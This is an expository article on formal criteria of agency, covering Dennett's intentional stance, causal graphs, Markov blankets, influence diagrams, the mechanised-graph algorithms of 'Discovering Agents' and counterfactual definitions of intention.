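# Formal Criteria for Agency: Causal Graphs, Markov Blankets and Free Energy

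## What a formal criterion of agency has to decide, and the tools it uses

In biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is commonly understood as a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People and animals are the standard examples. A formal criterion of agency replaces this loose description with a mathematical test for identifying which parts of a fully described physical or computational system, if any, are agents. One family of tests uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what directly causes what. Another starts from a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket and describes whatever lies inside it as minimising a quantity called free energy.

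*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) explains why agency is hard to define. Suppose the laws of physics are the same everywhere and determine everything that happens, perhaps with some randomness. The same laws then apply to a volume of space with a human in it and an equal volume without one, and nothing in them distinguishes making something happen from having something happen to you. The difference between the two volumes must therefore lie in how their matter is organised or how it behaves. A criterion for agency also has to do more than find stable objects. Biehl's own measure picks out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, and a soap bubble is such a pattern. Nor can the criterion simply look for biology, if we accept the principle in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*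 (2026) that two systems with the same informational properties should be described in the same terms, whatever they are made of.

### Two informal starting points

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes to settle such questions by looking at what predicts behaviour. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses its physical constitution and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour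 the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance lets us make predictions about a person or a chess computer that we could not in practice make any other way. He raises the objection that the stance works on everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. If we credit the lectern with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, it behaves exactly as predicted. He replies that this prediction is worthless, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

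Dennett denies that this reply makes agency a fact about human ignorance, even though a good enough physicist would never need the stance. He argues that adopting the stance is optional, but how well it would work is objective. Martians who could compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

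Dennett puts the thermostat at the bottom of his scale. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs but says they have little content, because the same device with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes tightening the test with a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but the animal's goal does. A plain thermostat seems weak by this standard, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

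Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, look inside the system instead. They require individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a living cell does by building its own membrane. A desk with its lamp and papers, by contrast, is a "workplace" only because somebody finds it handy to group them.

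Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo it. This condition gave them trouble. If the source is whatever supplies the energy, a gliding bird does not count, because the wind does most of the work. If the source is whatever has the most statistical influence, a diver hardly counts, because the dive is physically almost the same event as an accidental fall. So they settle for modulation. Write S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment, and let each drive the other:

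dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Q stands for the conditions on the coupling, and so far the description is symmetric. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, Δp = H_T(S), in which the system changes some subset p of those conditions over an interval T. The diver changes the conditions from solid ground to free fall by contracting their muscles, while the cliff makes no comparable change.

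Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food. The verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases show how the conditions combine:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
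| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They see one kind of organisation behind the conditions. An agent is a network of processes that would each run down alone but keep one another going, and the network adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain it. Metabolism is their clearest example. They also allow for such networks in sensorimotor loops or social habits, so an agent need not be alive. Barandiaran (2025) goes further in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, holding that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium give rise to a distinct form of causation.

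The two proposals disagree about the thermostat. Dennett counts it as a minimal case. By the reasoning of Barandiaran and colleagues it should fail, because whoever turned the dial supplied its norm and the device survives in a cold room. Neither proposal is precise enough yet to calculate. Formal criteria have to specify details such as how much better the intentional stance must predict than physics does, and exactly when one process depends on another. Many of them, as *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) observes, do this by modelling the agent from the outside.

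### Six test systems

A handful of examples do much of the work in these debates, and each is awkward for somebody.

A rock is the standard example of a non-agent, but it is still easy to misclassify. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow, but only by accident, so a criterion based only on how well its behaviour serves some outcome would wrongly count it as an agent.

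A thermostat is the borderline case. One can describe it by a rule (start heating when the temperature falls below the setting) or by a goal (keep the temperature near the setting), and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a learned policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program has acquired through training, the paper finds that the description by goal is much simpler. Its example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, to win at Go, takes only a few words to state.

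Two pendulums hanging from a shared beam influence each other through the beam. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) accept that their free energy description applies to coupled pendulums, which nobody would readily call autonomous, and they take seriously the worry that the description is therefore too broad. A cell is a much easier case because it makes its own boundary and keeps itself alive by what it does, so both Kirchhoff and colleagues and Barandiaran and colleagues rely on it as an example. The last test system is a group, such as a football team or a government. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues count both as agents in the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. The members of a team are already agents, which leaves open whether the team is an additional one.

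### Causal graphs, interventions and blankets

Both families take their mathematics from causal and probabilistic modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is among the field's most influential recent authors.

One small example is enough to introduce the tools. A heater on a timer warms a room. The weather outside also affects the room, and it determines whether there is ice on the pond. A thermometer hangs on the wall. In arrows:

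heater → room temperature ← outdoor temperature → ice on the pond

room temperature → thermometer reading

This is a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, uses a graph of the same shape, with letters in place of heaters and ponds.

A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable. In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out, the equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of one another. If the heater is worth 12 degrees, the equation for the room is

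room = outdoor + 12 × heater + noise

with the heater at 1 for on and 0 for off. The thermometer's equation is simply reading = room + noise.

The equations earn their keep when somebody interferes. Suppose the thermometer reads 30 degrees. As an observation, that is good evidence of a hot room. Now suppose someone got the reading by holding a match under the thermometer. In the model this is an intervention, in symbols do(reading = 30). It strikes out the equation for the reading, puts the constant 30 in its place and leaves the rest alone. The arrow from the room to the thermometer has gone, and the reading no longer carries any news about the room:

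P(room | do(reading = 30)) = P(room), although P(room | reading = 30) ≠ P(room)

A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a different one that can use the same inputs. For example, replacing the heater with a cooling unit changes the room's equation to outdoor − 12 × heater + noise, so turning on the switch now cools the room. This is the interesting kind of intervention for agency because it changes what an action brings about.

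The example uses a timer because a thermostat would add an arrow from the thermometer back to the heater, creating a loop, which ordinary causal graphs cannot contain. The usual fix is to give every variable a time index, so that the reading at noon affects the heater a minute later, which affects the room a minute after that.

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third variable C if, once C is known, learning either one gives no further information about the other, so that P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C). The heater and the thermometer reading are correlated, but they are independent given the room temperature, because the heater affects the reading only through the room temperature. The room temperature and the pond ice are correlated because the outdoor temperature affects both, and they are independent given the outdoor temperature.

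Colliders work the other way round. A collider is a common effect of two variables, as the room temperature is of the heater and the weather. The heater's timer does not depend on the weather, so the heater and the weather are independent. But once we know that the room is at 10 degrees, each gives evidence about the other. The heater is almost certainly on if it is −2 outside and almost certainly off if it is 10 outside.

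These rules let us find, for any variable, the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest useless as evidence about it. This set is the variable's Markov blanket in Pearl's original sense, or Pearl blanket. It consists of the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the children's other parents. The heater has no parents in the graph, and its only child is the room temperature, whose other parent is the outdoor temperature. The heater's Pearl blanket therefore contains just those two temperatures. The outdoor temperature belongs in it, even though no arrow joins it to the heater, because the room temperature is a collider. If we knew only that the room was at 10 degrees, ice on the pond would still be evidence that the heater was on.

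In larger networks, using a variable's Pearl blanket considerably reduces the computation needed. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example from a network with 18 hidden variables, where one variable's Pearl blanket has six members. A standard approximation for that variable can average over those six instead of all seventeen others.

But a Pearl blanket is a property of the model. If we leave the weather and the pond out of the graph, the heater's blanket shrinks to the room temperature, even though nothing in the room has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues use the term "Friston blanket" for the much stronger idea that a blanket is the real boundary between a physical thing and its surroundings.

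### Influence diagrams

No variable in the heater graph represents a choice. Influence diagrams add choices by sorting variables into three types. An agent sets the decision variables to try to raise the utility variables, and chance variables cover everything else. The three types are usually drawn as squares, diamonds and circles, respectively.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three cells and whose decision is to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise, which makes its position a chance variable. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the utility is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The diagram is decision → position → utility. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,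 and going left has 0.3, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes right.

A decision variable has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns the available information into a choice. With the policy added, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Arrows into a decision show what information is available when it is made. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a program that predicts students' university grades is given each student's gender and high school, so both have arrows into the prediction. In this imaginary cohort, gender has no effect on grades and carries no information about them, so the program can predict just as well without it. We can therefore use conditional independence to find which information could help a decision-maker without first working out the best policy.

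An influence diagram alone can't be used to distinguish an agent from a rock, because the modeller chooses which variables to draw as squares, the symbol for decisions. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume the answer. If a modeller draws a square for the size of the rock in the pipe and a diamond for the reduced flow, the diagram represents the rock as an excellent decision-maker. Modellers need a way to justify the square by facts about the system.

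Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, sorts the many proposed criteria by what they appeal to. He places the free energy principle among methods that predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it were an agent, and the proposal of Kenton and colleagues among methods that look for causes. MacDermott and colleagues list both adaptation and separation from the environment among the ways a system can be more or less of an agent. The causal family builds on adaptation and defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. The free energy family builds on separation and requires even a rudimentary agent to have a Markov blanket, a boundary between the states inside it and the states outside.

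## Agents as systems that adapt when their actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would probably change that price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out. By contrast, a rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, even though water could then get past. The paper turns this definition into a series of experiments. Someone who could run them all could use the results to draw an influence diagram, with evidence for which variables are decisions (squares) and which are utilities (diamonds).

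The definition concerns what a system would do under other conditions, so a record of what it actually did isn't enough to determine whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think compression-based tests can give wrong results for systems like the rock, because those tests use only actual behaviour. Others have since adopted the definition, including *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its account of "functional agency" in AI systems on it.

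### Turning rules into variables

The influence diagram for the mouse on the icy floor runs D → X → U, from its decision to its position to its utility. The iciness of the floor is implicit in the equation for X, and the likely location of the cheese is implicit in the equation for U, but neither has its own variable in the diagram. To find out whether the mouse would adapt if the iciness changed, we need to add a variable for it.

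Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable V a mechanism variable, M_V, which fixes how V depends on its direct causes. The mouse has three:

- M_X is the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, at first 0.75.
- M_U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, at first 0.9.
- M_D is the mouse's policy.

A mechanised causal graph contains ordinary variables and mechanism variables, and arrows can run from one mechanism variable to another. Unlike arrows between ordinary variables, these arrows can form loops, because two players in a game can each adapt to the other's policy.

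An experimenter can now interfere with the mouse's position in two ways. One is to pick the mouse up after it has moved and put it down on the left. This changes X on a single occasion, and the mouse can't prepare for it. The other is to polish the ice and leave it polished, which changes M_X and lets the mouse adapt. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with repeated trials. An intervention on a mechanism variable applies in every trial, and the experimenter finds out the mouse's policy by watching many trials after the mouse has finished learning.

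Arrows between mechanism variables contradict a common assumption in causal machine learning, that a system's mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, air cools with altitude in the same way whether a country is flat or mountainous. An agent's policy is not independent in this way, because the agent fits it to the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on independence are only safe for data from processes without agents, which probably excludes much sociological data.

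### Which arrows the mouse reveals

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese when it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If it goes left, its chance is one minus this. Going right is therefore better exactly when (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive, that is, when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

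| p (keeps its footing) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance going right | Chance going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Suppose the experimenter starts with p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, then changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse find out. The best policy flips from right to left. If the mouse's behaviour flips too, there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. Changing p to 0.25 instead also flips the best policy, which gives an arrow from M_X to M_D. The change has to be big enough to flip the best policy. If q only drops to 0.6, going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45, so even a perfectly rational mouse will keep going right.

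Both arrows run into the policy, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To separate means from ends, Kenton and colleagues use structural mechanism interventions. Such an intervention gives a variable a new rule under which it ignores its ordinary direct causes:

P(V | direct causes of V, do(M_V = m)) = P(V | do(M_V = m))

An arrow from M_W to M_V is terminal (in the paper, a "terminal edge") if it meets two conditions:

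1. M_V still responds to M_W when the experimenter has cut W off from the variables it affects.
2. M_V no longer responds to M_W when the experimenter has cut V off from the variables it affects.

The experimenter first tests the effect of the ice by giving the mouse cheese in 90% of trials, wherever it ends up, so that getting cheese no longer depends on position. How slippery the floor is no longer affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese, so its policy stops responding to the ice, and the arrow from M_X to M_D fails condition 1.

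U affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the policy still responds to where the cheese is. The arrow from M_U to M_D is therefore terminal. If the experimenter then tilts the floor so that the mouse always slides to the right, whatever it chooses, neither choice is better than the other, so moving the cheese no longer changes the policy.

Condition 2 excludes things that respond without having anything to gain. For example, a damp climate warps a wooden door, so the rule for how the door swings depends on the rule for the weather. But the door would warp just as much if nothing depended on whether it opened.

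### From experiments to an influence diagram

Algorithm 1 in *Discovering Agents* builds the mechanised causal graph:

1. Pick two variables, W and V, of either sort. Hold all the others fixed and vary W. If V's distribution changes under any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V.
2. Do this for every ordered pair.
3. Check that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it and that no ordinary variable points to a mechanism variable. If not, stop, because the variables don't form a mechanised causal graph.
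4. Test every arrow between mechanism variables against the two conditions above and label the terminal ones.

The mouse example has six variables, which form thirty ordered pairs. The experimenter should find seven arrows: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism variable to its own ordinary variable, and one each from M_X and M_U to M_D. Only the arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal.

Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an influence diagram:

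1. For every terminal arrow from M_W to M_V, mark V as a decision and W as a utility.
2. Mark everything else as chance.
3. Give the same colour to all decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link together, directly or by way of others. Each colour stands for one agent.
4. Remove the mechanism variables and keep the arrows between ordinary variables.

For the mouse, D becomes a square, U a diamond and X a circle, as in the diagram we would have drawn ourselves. For the rock, the ordinary variables are its size and the flow of water. When the experimenter widens the pipe, the mechanism for the flow changes but the mechanism for the rock's size does not. There are no arrows between mechanism variables, so both ordinary variables stay circles, and Algorithm 2 returns a plain causal graph with no agent. Thermostats and trained policies are harder to classify, because the result depends on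 whether we count the process that created them as part of the system.

Algorithm 1 may have to try each pair of variables under every combination of values of the other variables, so its running time may grow much faster than the number of pairs. In the discussion below a summary post he wrote with colleagues, Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. For large systems, he suggests merging variables. He expects that merging would rarely hide whether there is any agent at all, though it could change how many agents appear and which variables count as decisions.

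### What the guarantee rests on

Kenton and colleagues prove a correctness theorem for a real system that is a game, with a true influence diagram that shows its decisions, utilities and players. If five assumptions hold, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns exactly that diagram.

| | Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If we link each decision to those of its agent's utilities that it affects directly or through non-utility variables, each connected cluster is one whole agent, with at least one decision and one utility. | Every decision has a utility that gives it away, and the colours separate the agents correctly. |
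| 2 | Every agent plays a best response in every situation, under any intervention on the mechanisms. | When a different policy becomes better, the policy changes. |
| 3 | An agent with several equally good policies always picks by the same fixed order. | Policies never change for no reason, so there are no spurious arrows. |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanism variables with incoming terminal arrows. | Nothing except a decision becomes a square. |
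| 5 | The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its direct causes. | The experimenter can always set up a case in which a given decision matters, and one in which it doesn't. |

The proof starts with any real decision D, which by assumption 1 affects some utility U of the same agent. By assumption 5, the experimenter can make every variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0. By assumption 2, the agent chooses D = 1. The experimenter then inverts the rule for U and the agent switches to D = 0, which reveals an arrow from M_U to M_D. Finally, the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects. All policies are now equally good, so by assumption 3 the agent stops switching, and the arrow is terminal.

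A variable W that is not a utility cannot produce a terminal arrow. If W's effects are cut off and the other mechanisms are held fixed, changing W's mechanism M_W does not change any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond.

Detecting a decision requires much less than getting the whole diagram right. According to Kenton and colleagues, the algorithms will detect a decision, perhaps along with some false positives, if the model includes the utility or a variable on the path to it, the agent cares about that variable enough for it to shape the policy, the experimenter can intervene to change which policy is best, and the agent can respond.

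### How a wrong diagram hides an incentive

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic produces Q, a list of the expected reward for each possible action. The actor uses this list to choose an action A. The action affects the state S of the environment, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y, the expected reward listed in Q for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y equals R.

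Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole plainly works to bring about rewarding states. An influence diagram can hide this. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem with a reasonable-looking diagram in which the critic makes the only decision and the actor is a chance variable. In that diagram, neither S nor R lies on a path from the critic's decision to the critic's utility. By the standard rule for single-agent diagrams, the system then has no instrumental control incentive over S or R, meaning no incentive to influence them as a means to higher utility. Someone using the diagram to check the system for safety would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

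Running the two algorithms reveals the mistake. The actor's policy responds to changes in how its utility Y depends on the critic's list, and this arrow is terminal, so A is a decision too. An arrow also runs from M_S to M_Q, but none runs from M_S to M_A. When actions start leading to different states, the figures in the critic's list have to change. The actor's policy does not change while that list stays fixed, so the actor adapts only after the critic has.

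The corrected diagram has two agents, so the single-agent rule doesn't apply to it. This removes the false conclusion that there is no incentive to influence S or R, but a correct analysis would need a concept of incentives for several agents acting together. Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram, A → S → R, with one decision and the reward as the utility. This diagram does show the expected incentives to influence S and R.

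But what entitles anyone to use the coarse diagram? Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that the earlier paper gave no argument, and they supply one. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding interventions on the mechanisms of both always have matching results. In their version of the example there are two actions and two states. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's best figure for action a is

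(1 − s_a) r₀ + s_a r₁

and the actor picks whichever action has the higher figure. A single agent who simply wanted the reward would compare the same two numbers. Say that s₀ is 0.2, s₁ is 0.8 and only state 1 brings a reward. The figures are 0.2 and 0.8, and both models choose action 1. If the reward moves to state 0, the figures swap and both models choose action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all the interventions that the coarse model can represent.

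Mechanised graphs also revealed a problem in earlier work on recommender systems. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the model was made. If the developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the predicted clicks, and so changes the recommendation policy. By the test of adaptation, the system is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary influence diagram is the same whether or not the model was fitted to past clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust incentives read off such a diagram only when decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms respond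 to other mechanisms.

### Two agents taken for one, and an agent missed

*Discovering Agents* includes two examples that violate assumption 1, and the method fails on both.

The first is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot take turns and share a single utility. The human knows this utility, and the robot has to infer it from the human's moves. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but terminal arrows link all four decisions to the same utility. Algorithm 2 therefore gives the decisions the same colour and merges the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix the colouring step, perhaps by checking whether the policies depend on one another in a loop.

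Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which merging two players with identical goals into one agent can lead to a false prediction. Each player picks 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both pick 1, both get 1 if they both pick 0, and neither gets anything if they differ. One agent making both picks would always choose 1 and 1, but two separate players can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. If each player instead chooses on the assumption that the other will then respond as well as possible, both pick 1 and the merged model is accurate. So the number of agents in this game depends on how the players reason, which Algorithm 2 doesn't take into account.

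Jørgensen and colleagues also test whether larger groups behave like single agents. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and the simulated interventions change how much individual citizens want to pollute. The researchers predict the resulting pollution with a model that treats each country as one agent with its own utility function, and compare these predictions with a baseline that assumes pollution stays at its level before the intervention.

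| How each country votes | Reduction in prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Citizens state their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country takes the option with the highest total utility | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The result for the first system is mostly a check on the method, because the country's utility there is the sum of its citizens' utilities and the one-agent model is exact. The median vote result is more informative, because a country that votes this way need not act as if it had a utility function of the assumed form. With a random dictator, the one-agent model is worse than no model at all.

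The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* can also fail by missing an agent. Suppose one agent's decision A affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision B affects the utilities of both. The first agent can still benefit from changing its policy, because the second agent may change B in response. But Algorithm 1 holds all other policies fixed when it tests for a response. With the second agent's policy fixed, nothing the first agent does affects its own utility, so it has no reason to adapt and Algorithm 2 labels A as a chance variable. This gap is serious because threats, bribes and favours often work by changing what somebody else does.

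### Does assuming optimal play make the test circular?

The correctness theorem starts from a game that already has decisions, utilities and players who play optimally, which seems circular for a test meant to find agents.

The procedure is not circular, because someone running the algorithms supplies the results of interventions without assuming beforehand which variables are decisions. Like many theorems in statistics, the theorem assumes that the data come from a certain kind of model and shows that a method recovers it. But it gives no guarantee about the interesting cases, which are systems that nobody yet knows to be games.

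Assumption 4 is more of a problem than the assumption of optimal play. It states that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, and the proof uses it directly to rule out false positives when identifying decisions, so the theorem assumes that part of its conclusion. If some physical process met both conditions for a terminal arrow, the algorithms would label it a decision, and the only defence would be to insist that such processes don't exist or that this one is an agent after all.

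The assumption of optimal play guarantees that real agents respond when they should, and it lets us read a utility variable as something the agent wants. For example, a contrary mouse might always take the path less likely to lead to cheese. Its policy would respond to the ice and the cheese just as an ordinary mouse's does, but in the opposite direction. The algorithms check whether a distribution changes, not in which direction, so they would draw the same diagram for both mice, with the cheese as a utility. They can show that the cheese matters to the mouse, but we must assume optimal play to conclude that the mouse is trying to get it.

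Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by separating the variable from the utility function. They point out that two agents may both care about the number of bicycles in the world, while one wants more and the other wants fewer. In their definition, a variable's mechanism is an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality if its policy meets the standard in every context. The standard could be a perfect best response, approximately optimal play or a particular learning rule.

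The definition is so general that every variable, including the rock, is an agent relative to a constant utility function, since every policy is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the rock. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the abstraction, components whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot together form a non-trivial agent.

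Real agents fall short of optimal play, and MacDermott and colleagues claim a necessary and sufficient test only for ideal game-theoretic players. For other systems, they treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much adapting improves its performance and how many different changes it can cope with. For example, a person who notices the cold adapts quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. The yes-or-no test in *Discovering Agents* doesn't measure these differences of degree.

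### Where the mechanism variables come from

The algorithms require the modeller to specify in advance which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, objects that the theory gives no rule for choosing them. A modeller could draw a situation just like the mouse's with the iciness, the cheese distribution and the policy as ordinary variables. The causal structure would be the same, but the algorithms would find an agent in only one version. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the model must include utilities as variables, arguing that they are better understood as mental states that we hypothesise to explain behaviour.

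Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, made a similar point in the discussion of the summary post by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that to apply the definition to a physical system, we would have to know what counts as a policy, including whether a spinal reflex does. We would also have to know which of the policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions, since an action cannot go back in time and cause itself. He thought the clear definition was mostly useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents.

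Tom Everitt, another co-author of the paper, answered with a derivation from its appendix. Somebody repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and each choice X brings a payout U. The second round's policy depends on what happened in the first, so the first round's payout rule affects that policy through the first payout. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the graph, an arrow remains from the payout rule to the later policy. We then treat the payout rule as one variable across both rounds, and do the same for the policy. This gives a mechanised graph with an arrow from M_U (the payout rule) to M_X (the policy), and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the choice as a decision and the payout as its utility.

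The derivation resolves the worry about time, because an arrow from consequences to policy summarises a history in which earlier consequences shaped later choices. When a system meets the same situation repeatedly, the derivation also gives a principled way to tell mechanisms from ordinary variables, since the mechanisms are what stays the same from round to round once learning has finished. A one-off decision has no such history, so the modeller has to imagine one, and much of Carey's objection still applies. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to every ingredient of agency.

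Everitt thinks the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies how concepts such as influence, incentive and agency relate to one another. He considers it almost irrelevant whether anyone can run the algorithms on real systems.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises a more basic objection. It includes *Discovering Agents* among the accounts that describe agents from the outside, and argues that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that starts an action. This is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, whose arrows come from interventions and so represent causes, not just successful predictions. But an arrow into the mouse's policy doesn't show how the mouse adapts. It might learn by trial and error or reason about the ice.

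A system's behaviour can still reveal something about its internal structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a decision-maker that responds optimally to every mixture of local changes in its environment. It proves that, for almost all influence diagrams that meet two assumptions, these optimal policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and joint probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. The proof works by mixing two conditions in varying proportions and finding the point at which the best decision switches. A system that adapted this well would have to contain, in some form, the information in a causal model of its environment. The mouse still passes the test for being an agent, although it adapts to far less, only two changes on a floor with three cells.

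## Intention and control defined in causal graphs

An influence diagram shows what an agent chooses and what it wants. But a choice usually has many effects, and the agent acts for the sake of only some of them. Several researchers have used causal models to work out which ones. They start from a diagram whose decisions and utilities have already been identified, perhaps by the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, so their definitions can be used to determine what an agent intends, but not whether something is an agent. Attempts to define intention formally have a poor reputation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called such an attempt "the road to hell" in their book on multiagent systems.

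### What the agent would do if its action made no difference

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention counterfactually. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did if the action had made no difference to that outcome. To determine what the agent would have done, they assume that it maximises expected utility (EU) given its beliefs, which they represent as probabilities over causal models.

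An agent that does a intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set Y for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Y fixed at the values that a would give it)

for at least one alternative action a′, and no smaller part of Y meets the same condition. Once everything in Y is sure to turn out as a would make it, the agent has no further reason to do a.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If we ignore the risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 to him. If only one of them were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant it. If both were going to die anyway, leaving it at home would also be worth 100, and he would have no reason to plant it. The smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that removes his reason to plant the bomb contains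 both deaths, so he intends to affect both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough to remove his reason, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to bring about a particular value. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the value must be possible given the action, and no other possible value may have a higher expected utility.

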